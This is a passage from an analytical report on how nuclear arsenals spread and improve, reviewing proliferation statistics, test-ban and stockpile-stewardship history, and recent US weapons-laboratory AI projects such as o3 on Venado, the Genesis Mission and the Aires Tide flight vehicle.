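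In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they faced security threats. This looks more like the AI case, because the help was general, legal and not intended for weapons. Causation might partly run the other way, however, since a government already interested in the bomb has a reason to sign more agreements.

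Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked at power reactors and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. States with a reactor running or under construction were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, or to acquire them once they had a weapons programme. Of the 17 countries he lists as pursuing nuclear weapons after 1954, only five had begun building a power reactor before that pursuit started, and only Argentina had one running by then.

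He also lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued nuclear weapons. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because seven of the countries inherited their reactors at independence and four never finished building one.

Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because a country can sign an agreement and train its scientists without building a power plant. Miller accepts that energy programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also attract scrutiny from inspectors and intelligence agencies. He adds that they make sanctions more damaging, since most reactors depend on foreign fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had working energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor. If Miller's explanation is correct, his finding offers little reassurance about AI, because a downloaded model gives a state technical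 help without a reactor to inspect or a fuel supply to cut off.

### Trying and succeeding

A factor can raise the risk of acquisition by leading a state to start a weapons programme or by helping it finish one. Kroenig's main model covers all countries and does not separate these two effects. His second model covers only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, so it isolates the effect on finishing. The comparison below uses hazard ratios converted from his coefficients.

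| Factor | All countries | Countries with a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive assistance | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Industrial capacity above a threshold | 31 | 26 |
| Long-running military rivalry | 11 | 4.6 (not significant) |
| Defence pact with a nuclear-armed state | 0.17 | 0.44 (not significant) |

The data are too limited to conclude from the table that threats make states seek nuclear weapons and that ability decides whether they succeed. The second model has only 398 country-years, and the fall in the rivalry estimate is smaller than its margin of error. Even for sensitive assistance, the second model's 95% confidence interval runs from a ratio of about 1.1 to about 17.

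Kroenig's broader conclusion is that differences between countries depend on which states can get the bomb, not which ones want it. This also seems too strong, because in his all-country model the estimate for rivalry is larger than the one for sensitive assistance, though less certain.

Regime type is a clearer example of why the two questions, which states seek nuclear weapons and which succeed, need separate answers. Earlier studies had found that it made little or no difference to whether a state sought them. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) challenged that result and argued that dictatorships built around one leader are more likely to try. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer found that such rulers, including Saddam and Gaddafi, tend to run their programmes badly. If both findings are right, this kind of rule leads to more attempts and more failures, and a study that looked only at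 which states acquired the bomb might find no effect.

How often attempts fail depends on what counts as an attempt. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Two summaries of Bleek's work put the number that launched programmes at 17 and 16, so about six in ten of those states succeeded. Adding the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to Miller's list of 17 gives 20 attempts, of which half succeeded.

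The date of the attempt matters more. The later projects in Hymans's count had a 30% success rate, which is probably a good starting point for estimating a new programme's prospects, though it comes from only ten cases.

### How far to trust the models

The sharpest early criticism of these studies was about their data. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) listed five serious problems. They wrote that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold under other reasonable dates. Researchers also overlook influences such as prestige and bureaucratic power, they argued, and often use poor proxies for what they want to measure.

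Kroenig's and Miller's studies both include ambiguous cases. Kroenig dates Pakistan's bomb to 1990, eight years before its first test, and concedes that dating untested weapons takes "some guesswork". Miller's only example of a state with a working power reactor before its weapons programme is Argentina, and scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever meant to acquire the bomb. Kroenig got similar results when he reran his models with alternative dates of acquisition. This partly answers the complaint for his study, but changing the dates doesn't account for influences that nobody has measured.

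In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested 31 proposed causes of proliferation in three ways. First, he repeatedly changed the other variables in the model to see whether each cause kept its apparent effect. Second, he used cross-validation, fitting models to part of the data and using them to predict the rest. Third, he used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees and can detect complicated patterns. Most of the variables failed to explain the record well, and even more failed to improve predictions. With random forests, no variable consistently explained the record or improved predictions.

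This weakens the case for the proposed causes, but it doesn't show that they have no effect. Kroenig's main model covers at most nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years, so always predicting "no bomb this year" would be right more than 99.8% of the time. If a researcher sets aside part of such data for testing, the result may depend on two or three countries. Bell also points out that the models often miss indirect causes. For instance, industrial growth might lead to a nuclear research establishment that later lobbies for a bomb.

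In *Predicting Proliferation*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) responded to the weakness in prediction by using statistical learning to build a model designed to forecast proliferation. They judged theories by how well each forecast cases outside the original sample. Better methods can extract more information from the historical record, but it still contains few nuclear powers.

Latency is harder still to study. Scholars had data on weapons programmes well before they had comparable data on states that could build a bomb but had chosen not to, and they still can't say with much confidence why some of those states later pursue one.

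### Ability and willingness: an illustrative calculation

The expected number of new nuclear states is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance that an attempt succeeds. The figures below are illustrative, not forecasts, although the starting chance of 30% happens to match the success rate in Hymans's later group. The last column assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently.

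| Scenario | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected new nuclear states | Chance of no new nuclear state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 30% | 1.2 | 24% |
| AI improves ability | 4 | 45% | 1.8 | 9% |
| More states try | 8 | 30% | 2.4 | 6% |
| Both | 8 | 45% | 3.6 | 1% |

Doubling the attempts from four to eight adds twice as many expected nuclear states as raising the chance of success from 30% to 45%, partly because doubling is the bigger change. Six attempts at 30% would give 1.8 expected nuclear states, the same as four at 45%. But the chance of success cannot exceed 100%. Even if AI made every attempt succeed, four attempts could produce only four new nuclear states, whereas the number of attempts can keep growing.

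The two changes also affect each other. If a bomb looked easier to build, more governments might try, and AI would then have raised both numbers. The newcomers might be weaker states that the difficulty had previously put off. Four extra attempts with a 15% chance of success each would bring the total to 1.8, the same total as the improvement in ability would produce. The attempts may also not be independent, since one country's success can frighten a neighbour into starting its own programme.

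Most tests of AI and nuclear weapons measure whether an AI system can help someone with a technical task, which affects only the chance that an attempt succeeds. Allison and Herzog's formal model also includes the number of attempts, which depends on what governments fear and want. An AI system that gave no technical help could still raise that number by making a rival look more dangerous.

None of the studies has a variable for access to expert help from AI, and Kroenig's data stop in 2000. Adding one now would not help much, because these studies compare countries that had something with countries that lacked it, and open-weight models reach almost every country at about the same time. A researcher would have to compare the years before and after the models became available, when alliances, treaties and wars were changing too. Bleek counts 16 or 17 programmes since the late 1930s, about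 two a decade, so it could take several decades to gather enough new attempts to detect even a large effect.

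## How existing arsenals were improved before AI

The statistical models drop a country once it has the bomb, so evidence on vertical proliferation has to come from warhead counts, test records and the history of weapons laboratories and factories.

### Warhead numbers since the Cold War

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83%. Both figures are estimates from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) update for the Federation of American Scientists. Most of the fall happened in the 1990s, though officials often credit recent arms control agreements for it.

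The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. The military stockpile, which excludes retired warheads, is growing. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth consecutive year. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) puts the increase at roughly 130. China accounts for only about 20 of these, and part of the rest comes from a revised estimate of Russia's forces, so a single year's change shouldn't be given much weight.

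| State | Military stockpile, January 2026 | Total with retired warheads | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Estimate up, partly a revision |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Roughly stable |
| China | 620 | 620 | Growing |
| France | 290 | 370 | Stable, increase announced |
| Britain | 225 | 225 | Stable, ceiling raised to 260 |
| India | 190 | 190 | Growing |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Stable, likely to grow |
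| Israel | 90 | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Growing |
| All nine | 9,745 | 12,187 | |

Most of these numbers are informed guesses. Britain stopped publishing its figures in 2021 and France in early 2026, and the expiry of New START ended the Russian and American declarations. Israel has made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, but the estimate of 90 is based largely on how many missiles and aircraft it has to carry them.

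The American figures are the most reliable. The United States declared that it had 3,822 warheads in September 2017 and 3,748 in September 2023, a drop of 2% in six years. In those years it was also working to replace or rebuild nearly every part of its arsenal, but a count of warheads does not capture that work.

### Better weapons

Accuracy is the clearest example of arsenals improving in quality while shrinking in number. By a rule of thumb in the strategic literature, a warhead's effect on a hardened target, such as a missile silo, is proportional to Y^(2/3) / d², where Y is the explosive yield and d is the typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore increases the effect as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Engineers can test guidance systems without a nuclear explosion, so a ban on nuclear tests hardly limits improvements in accuracy.

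The American B61-12 bomb has a guided tail that its predecessors lacked. The United States finished producing it in 2024, and in 2025 completed the first B61-13, a version meant for "certain harder and large-area military targets".

Putting several warheads on one missile has a similar effect. Kristensen and Korda discuss these systems, called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), under the heading of vertical proliferation. All five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have them. India tested a missile with MIRVs in 2024, while Pakistan went more than six years between successive tests of its own. China had the technology by the early 1980s but didn't deploy it until 2014, so something other than technical ability held it back for some thirty years. It apparently hasn't put MIRVs on the missiles in its three new silo fields.

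Governments have also widened their choice of yields. By early 2020 the US Navy had deployed the W76-2, a low-yield version of its main submarine warhead. In an August 2026 speech quoted by Perry World House, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the United States would concentrate on "rationally employable, limited options".

Some upgrades add little. The United States plans to replace all 1,900 of its submarine missile warheads with new ones containing a less sensitive explosive, to reduce the risk of an accident that scatters plutonium. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) points out that no ballistic missile warhead has ever had such an accident, and that the warheads on the current missile sit close to rocket propellant that can detonate as readily as conventional explosive.

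### Test explosions and the effort to ban them

At least eight countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, according to *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (Spaulding, 2026). The Hoover Institution counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Russian and 45 Chinese. A test showed designers whether a new weapon worked and gave them measurements for the next one.

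The physicists of the Nth Country Experiment thought they could trust a crude first bomb without a test, but not a thermonuclear weapon. North Korea's record fits their judgement. It tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Two of the earlier explosions yielded 10 to 20 kilotons, and the last exceeded 150. A test ban should therefore do most to slow a state that already has a simple bomb and wants an advanced one.

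Supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), negotiated in Geneva between 1994 and 1996, promoted it partly as a way to limit improvements to nuclear weapons. The White House (1996) said the treaty was meant, among other things, to "constrain the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" and to end the development of advanced new types. *Text of the Treaty*, from the treaty's own organisation (CTBTO), states the aim more strongly, describing the ban as a way to prevent upgrades to existing weapons.

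The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* says the ban is expected to constrain both "horizontal" and "vertical" proliferation, but does not prohibit new types of weapon or improvements to old ones. The treaty bans only nuclear explosions, so it allows a government to design any nuclear weapon that it can develop without one.

India tried to close this gap. The Acronym Institute records that in January 1996 its negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, proposed a preamble that would have made ending qualitative improvement the treaty's main objective. By June she was complaining that the draft seemed "shaped more by the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than by disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). At the same session, Sirous Nasseri of Iran objected that a treaty allowing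 simulations and "sub-critical tests" was not comprehensive. India was also protecting its own nuclear option. Ghose refused any restraint on its capability while neighbouring states continued their programmes, and India tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 187 signatories but has not entered into force, because nine states that must ratify it have not done so. It has still worked as an informal ban. North Korea is the only country known for certain to have tested since 1998, and in January 2026 the world passed its longest period without a nuclear explosion since 1945.

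The ban on nuclear testing has not prevented arsenals from growing. China says it has kept its testing moratorium since 1996, yet it has added hundreds of warheads in the past few years. The United States alleges that China secretly carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020, which China denies. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) quotes the head of the test-ban treaty organisation as saying that its sensors recorded two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test, far too weak to identify. Even if the allegation is true, one small test would not explain an expansion on this scale, which depends on missiles, silos and fissile material.

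### From testing to simulation

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Congress imposed a temporary halt on testing soon afterwards, and President Clinton extended it. The weapons laboratories then had to vouch for aging warheads without nuclear tests.

Stockpile stewardship has three main parts. Technicians take warheads out of the stockpile and inspect them for signs of ageing. Scientists run experiments on materials and components, including subcritical experiments, which use high explosive on plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. One subcritical experiment, in Nevada in 2004, compared cast and wrought plutonium. Scientists then use computer simulations to estimate what the findings mean for the performance of the whole weapon.

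The simulations had to become much better than those of the testing era, when designers could simplify the physics in their codes and adjust the results to match test data. An ageing warhead may develop a flaw that nobody tested, so the code has to predict the flaw's effect from the underlying physics. Cracks and patches of corrosion are also rarely symmetrical, so simulating them requires three dimensions and far more computing power.

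The laboratories got that computing power through what is now the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme. One of its first machines, ASCI Red, passed a trillion calculations a second in 1996. El Capitan, installed at Livermore in 2024, is more than a million times as fast. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), written by the programme's staff, describes the programme's job as providing simulations to "design, certify, and qualify" the American stockpile. The computers used to certify old warheads as part of maintenance are also used to design new ones, which is vertical proliferation.

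### The dispute over stewardship

Critics said from the beginning that these tools would defeat the purpose of a test ban, because states with long test records could keep improving their weapons by simulation while newcomers could not. The Indian analyst Jasjit Singh told Outlook India that the treaty set the framework for a new qualitative arms race by leaving non-explosive testing legal. The Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) still lists simulations and subcritical tests among the treaty's main points of controversy.

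Defenders replied that stewardship made the ban possible, because no president would have a technical reason to resume testing if the laboratories could keep old warheads safe and reliable without it. Spaulding, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes testing, argues that experiments and computing have largely removed the need for full-scale tests. Both sides assume that the tools work but disagree about what governments will do with them.

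The record on reliability favours the defenders. Rusten notes that the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that the United States has no need to test. Officials have an interest in vouching for a programme they run, so JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, provides better evidence. It found that plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, are "aging slowly", with changes that "do not call into question present weapons performance" (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*).

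The critics' prediction is harder to judge. On the public record, the United States has not added a warhead with an entirely untested nuclear design since 1992. But it has given old designs new military uses, first with a bomb it adapted in 1997 to penetrate the ground and later with the W76-2 and the two recent B61 bombs. A country targeted by these weapons would care little whether their nuclear components were new. The critics were right that improvement would continue, but for about thirty years most of it came from changes to delivery, guidance and yield. Much of that would have been possible under a test ban even without the supercomputers.

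They may yet be right about new designs. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) describes a leaked February 2026 memo in which David Beck, a senior official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), told his staff to demonstrate at least two "novel" weapons by the end of 2028. The NNSA builds and maintains American warheads. A start-up is also building a fusion plant in New Mexico that will expose weapon parts to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast. Such testing helps to ensure that old weapons still work and that new designs will have the desired effect, according to *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (nuclear-news, 2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report.

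The defenders also claimed that stewardship would remove the reason to test, but this was true only of technical reasons. In October 2025 President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon said that this did not mean nuclear explosions, but in February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests (The Express Tribune, *US will match Chinese low-yield N-tests*, 2026). He was still defending the preparations in August (Salem, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, 2026).

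Yeaw's argument rests on alleged Chinese testing, and he has not claimed that American warheads are failing. The technical case for resuming tests is thin. The Hoover Institution quotes a National Research Council finding that very low-yield tests would be "of limited value" to the United States compared with its stewardship tools. Rusten thinks that China, with only 45 past tests to learn from, would arguably gain much more than the United States if everyone resumed testing.

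### What held improvement back

Three limits stand out in this record, and AI would have to move at least one of them to speed up vertical proliferation.

The first is confidence. Laboratories that can't test have good reason to stay close to designs that once worked, because simulations are most trustworthy near the conditions in which they have been checked. Faster computing lets designers examine more options, but it doesn't produce new test results. Ahrens and colleagues acknowledge that they have few full-scale experiments and a limited number of underground tests to train a machine-learning model on. This shortage is a bigger problem for a state with data from 45 tests than for one with data from 1,030.

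Production has been a tighter limit for the United States. According to CSIS's *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*, the country built more than 70,000 warheads during the Cold War, which works out to well over a thousand a year. It then lost much of its ability to make pits. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the law required at least 10 new pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, and that the NNSA would not say whether it had met the requirement. In April 2026 the energy secretary told Congress that the Los Alamos laboratory had "just begun" production, according to Salem (2026) in *EnergySec*.

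Beck's memo asks for 60 pits a year by the end of 2028. The United States has roughly 20,000 pits from dismantled weapons in storage, so it doesn't need to make a new one for each of its 3,700 warheads, which would take about 62 years even at that rate. The shortage of new pits therefore probably does more to delay new designs than to limit the number of warheads.

The factories lost some of their knowledge. Time describes managers at Los Alamos searching decades-old archives for pit-making expertise that had almost disappeared, a small-scale example of what MacKenzie and Spinardi call "uninvention". The United States also lost the ability to make some warhead materials. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced only in November 2026 that the country could again make one of them. AI could search the archives and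 perhaps find faults in new parts, but people would still have to build and run the plants.

Those plants are late and expensive. The main building of a new uranium facility in Tennessee will cost $7.45 billion instead of $4.73 billion, and a lithium plant at the same site will cost $6 billion, at least four times the original estimate. Both are about six years behind schedule. The second pit factory, in South Carolina, won't be ready until 2035. Poor planning is part of the cause. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 2023 that the pit programme had no comprehensive schedule, and Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that NNSA still hadn't produced an integrated one.

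New missiles have also run into trouble. The next American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost, so the missile it is meant to replace will stay in service until at least 2050. Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule and has failed in most of its test launches. Kristensen and Korda blame sanctions, poor work by Russian industry and the competing demands of the war in Ukraine. Better design software might have prevented some of the failures, but it would not have removed the sanctions or the demands of the war.

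Political decisions have stopped some projects and revived others, regardless of technical progress. In the 2000s, the American laboratories designed a Reliable Replacement Warhead that they expected to certify without a nuclear test. Congress cut off its funding in 2007. The Obama administration cancelled it in 2009 and restricted work on new warheads and new military capabilities. The Trump administration has since lifted those restrictions.

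## AI in the nuclear weapons laboratories

The American weapons laboratories began using machine learning years before ChatGPT appeared. In 2019 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combined several such efforts in a project called Vidya, which develops tools to make design work more efficient and support decisions about the stockpile.

Surrogate models are central to this work because they give designers approximate answers quickly. A designer can try many variations and save the slow simulation for the promising ones. The Department of Energy says on *AI*, its web page about national security uses, that surrogates are "dramatically speeding up" stockpile simulations, but it gives no figure. It also describes "digital twins", computer copies of existing weapons that help scientists predict how the real ones will age.

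Faster simulation doesn't solve the problem of knowing whether the results are right. A surrogate trained on a simulation copies the simulation's errors, and the laboratories have few full-scale results to check it against, as Ahrens and colleagues acknowledged. Livermore is clearly aware of the difficulty, since Vidya's goals include learning from sparse data and validating the models.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

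In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory agreed with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that began operating in 2024. According to Joshua Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

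By the end of August, the model, o3, was running on a classified network that Livermore and Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, also use. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed the study of plutonium ageing among the model's purposes. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, an article defending the use of AI in weapons work, NNSA head Brandon Williams (2026) writes that the classified computers have no outside connection, that only the US government sees the output, and that the model has guardrails configured for national security work.

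Los Alamos staff adopted o3 quickly. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a passage of Keating's report in which Gary Grider, a computing manager at Los Alamos, was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Los Alamos also counts hundreds of applications for OpenAI's models across the national laboratories, in science as well as security. These are measures of use, and neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI has published a measure of what o3 has contributed to warhead work. o3 is also old by the standards of late 2026, so its record at Los Alamos is weak evidence of what a current model could do there.

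NNSA plans to install two more powerful supercomputers, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos (NNSA, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them with NVIDIA processors, and NNSA expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. They will run both conventional simulations and AI agents. Williams predicts that they will cut the time for discovery "from months to minutes". This could be true of calculations, but experiments are very unlikely to speed up that much.

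### Fusion targets and part drawings

Livermore's Multi-Agent Design Assistant helps design targets for the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that compresses small capsules of fuel until they undergo fusion. The experiments matter to weapons scientists because they reproduce some of the extreme conditions of a thermonuclear detonation without a nuclear test. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) calls targets with a higher fusion yield "vital" to stockpile stewardship and to future fusion power.

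A scientist describes a design problem to the assistant in ordinary language. A specially trained language model then writes the complete input for a physics simulation and launches the simulation on El Capitan or a smaller supercomputer, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). Other agents manage the runs and propose new designs based on the results. People from all three weapons laboratories are involved.

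The laser limits how quickly targets can be tested. Livermore lowered its maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules because debris was affecting some of the beamlines, and has to refurbish one-ton optical units before it can raise the energy again. Designing targets faster may only lengthen the queue for the laser.

Sandia's projects are more mundane. Three engineers, each with less than five years at the lab, won NNSA funding for an AI assistant that checks the digital definitions of weapon parts for formatting mistakes and missing parameters. In Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence*, Max Anderton, one of the three, says such errors get past quality review and then delay the parts. The team is also building a tool to flag sensitive information before the classification office reviews a file, and another to turn written documents into engineering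 models. Other funded projects connect drawings to simulations and follow 3D-printed products through their life cycle.

Help with routine work could matter a good deal to the American weapons programme, which has lost years to poor scheduling and rework. A language model can read a parts file, for example, without any new knowledge of nuclear physics.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and experimental facilities through a common AI platform. In February 2026 the government published 26 research challenges for the mission, ranging from fusion energy to the electricity grid.

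Seven of them focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. An eighth arguably belongs with them, because it covers materials for "strategic deterrence" and includes AI agents that would invent and test ways to purify plutonium. Three of the eight deal with threats from elsewhere: responding to nuclear emergencies, tracing the origin of nuclear material and detecting proliferation. The other five concern the American arsenal.

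The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* proposes using AI to make old nuclear test data usable. The United States has more than eighty years of records from nuclear tests and experiments, but many exist only as handwritten notes, printed reports or photographs. The AI would read them, extract the data, and link it to the results of past tests in a form that simulations can use. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, told Scientific American that there was "no doubt" interesting material in the archive that nobody had found.

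This project comes closer than any other to easing the shortage of test data. It can recover old measurements that current designers have never seen, though it can't add new tests. The United States has the most to recover because it has tested more than any other country. The project might also preserve a little of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi feared would die out, where someone wrote it down.

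The challenge on automated experiments addresses backlogs at crowded facilities, which build up because experiments are slow to plan, document and analyse. NNSA wants AI agents that schedule experiments, adjust them as they run and compare live measurements with simulations, with human approval at set points. The department expects to learn more from each experiment and need fewer costly physical tests.

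A separate challenge covers the handoff from design to production. The design laboratories and the factories pass work back and forth in a process the department calls "slow and inefficient". The department proposes a shared digital model of the whole enterprise that would let designers see early whether a factory can make their design. The stated goal is to deliver new weapon systems "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost".

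In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) brought in more than 15 agencies, and the list grew to 33 challenges, as FedScoop reported. The nuclear entries fell from eight to six, apparently because a single broad challenge now covers experiments, design and production. The most direct of the six is new. For this challenge, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* sets out a plan to use AI agents to design, test and certify nuclear and conventional weapon components and whole systems, which it expects to shorten development "from years to months".

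The size of Genesis is a poor guide to how much AI is going into weapons, because the $5 billion also pays for work on childhood cancer, water forecasts and space data. By October the programme had chosen 297 projects in its first year across its whole scientific portfolio, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The challenges describe what the department hopes to do.

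### Aires Tide

NNSA presents Aires Tide as the first tangible demonstration of Genesis. Aires Tide is a cone-shaped flight test vehicle for measuring the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would be exposed to on the way to its target. The largest version is 11 feet (3.4 metres) tall. NNSA announced the vehicle on 24 June 2026 and displayed it on the National Mall in Washington the next day.

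The AI served as an interface between engineers and their simulation software. In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, said an engineer could ask, for example, for a structure that held the payload in place without overheating. The AI ran the simulations, compared the results and offered several options. The team then 3D-printed the body from a nickel alloy in less than a week.

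According to NNSA (2026), the vehicle was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". The announcement doesn't include the cost or duration of the traditional process. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and that the process would normally take about two years. By those figures, the work was a little under five times faster. It would have been seven times faster only if the usual process took almost three years.

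NNSA may have been comparing something narrower, such as manufacturing without design. The flight tests also came after the five months. Sandia dropped a half-scale version on 19 May, more than seven months after work began in October. If the normal two years include a flight test, the work up to that point was roughly three times as fast as usual.

The claim about cost is harder to check. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, also cites a 15-fold saving, but for producing the vehicles, so her figure may leave out staff time and the use of two of the government's largest supercomputers. Turner says the team has data for comparing cost and time, but neither he nor NNSA has published it.

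Even an exact figure would not isolate the effect of AI. Sandia attributes much of the saving to a manufacturing technique, printing the body as seven nested pieces at once instead of one at a time. Nobody compared the project with a similar team using the same printer without AI. The project was also a showcase that had the attention of three laboratories and a factory, and a routine programme would get less attention from them. Not all the credit belongs to Genesis either, since the work began the month before Trump launched it.

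The team released two smaller versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet in Utah and recovered one. These flights were modest tests, since a vehicle falling from the height of an airliner doesn't experience the speed or heat of re-entry from space. Sandia National Laboratories uses rockets for more demanding tests. In *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*, a Sandia engineer describes how vibration during re-entry strains some components and how flight data help the team check its models.

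Aires Tide shows that AI can help engineers design and build the structure around a payload more quickly. It provides no evidence on whether AI can design a working nuclear explosive, or whether anyone would certify one without a test. Sandia describes it as a concept demonstrator that is not for production. Williams makes large claims for the method but concedes that thermonuclear warheads have "unforgiving engineering requirements" and take years to develop.

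But most improvements to American weapons since 1992 have come from delivery, guidance and yield rather than new nuclear components. Cheaper and more frequent flight tests would help with delivery and guidance. Sandia expects the approach to help designers create new weapon systems with far less time and money. The approach may affect vertical proliferation sooner than any AI-designed warhead would.

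### Better weapons, faster replacement or more of them

The projects could change an arsenal in different ways. The last column below is a judgement based on their stated aims.

| Work | Stated aim | Most direct effect on the arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate models and digital twins | Faster simulation, prediction of ageing | Quality |
| Old test data | Records that simulations can use | Quality |
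| Fusion target design | Higher fusion yields in experiments | Quality, indirectly |
| Automated experiments | More information from each experiment | Quality, with some gain in speed |
| Weapon component design | Development in months instead of years | Faster replacement, and possibly new types |
| Design-to-production handoff, Sandia's part checks | Less rework | Faster replacement |
| Materials, including plutonium purification | New methods in days instead of months | Faster replacement, possibly larger numbers |

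Although none of these projects has a larger stockpile as its stated aim, the Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* describes one purpose of the original list as "deploying more and better nuclear weapons". "Better" is a fair reading, but whether there are more weapons depends on a political decision. A government that makes replacement warheads faster can dismantle the old ones or keep them, and AI would only remove a practical obstacle to keeping both old and new warheads.

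Design also accounts for only part of the time it takes to replace a weapon. Suppose a new warhead takes twelve years, including three years of design work that AI could speed up. If AI made that work seven times faster, the programme would still take about nine years and five months. These figures are illustrative, but the pattern would hold for any programme that spends most of its time on production, construction and approval.

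Plutonium cores are the clearest example of physical production limiting what AI can speed up. AI agents might take only days to find a better way to purify plutonium, but workers would still have to carry it out safely in a specially equipped building. Los Alamos has barely started producing cores, and the second factory is still years away. AI could help schedule the construction, inspect parts and draft safety documents, but it can't substitute for the factory itself.

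The Department of Energy identifies large metal castings and forgings as another bottleneck. The AI it proposes would shorten their design, simulation and testing. This would help if repeated redesign causes the delay, but much less if the country has too few foundries or skilled workers. The department doesn't specify which is the cause.

### The argument over speed

Williams thinks the whole point is to develop weapons faster. His agency wants to speed up planned upgrades and devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already in the programme. He argues that if a country can field tailored nuclear weapons quickly, its rivals have less reason to seek an advantage with novel weapons of their own. He calls this a "capabilities race" and denies that it is an arms race with Russia or China.

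By the definitions used here, a race to improve capabilities is vertical proliferation even if no arsenal grows. Williams's prediction that other countries will respond to American haste by holding back is also doubtful, because the Department of Energy is doing the opposite. It justifies its plan for faster weapon design by citing its adversaries' "clear intent" to speed up their own, and concludes that the United States can't risk falling behind.

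He is more convincing when he separates the design of weapons from decisions to use them, which he says belong to the president alone. Lin, who doesn't work for the government, sees AI in weapons research as the next step in a long history of computing. On that view, most objections to AI in the laboratories are the old objections to stockpile stewardship, applied to faster computers. But Lin also warns that many people wrongly treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth".

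Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* bases its case for AI on care as well as speed. It describes using AI alongside experiments and physics-based models, with an emphasis on validation, and gives the example of a camera system that checks 3D-printed parts layer by layer. Such a tool could make weapons safer and more reliable without making them more capable.

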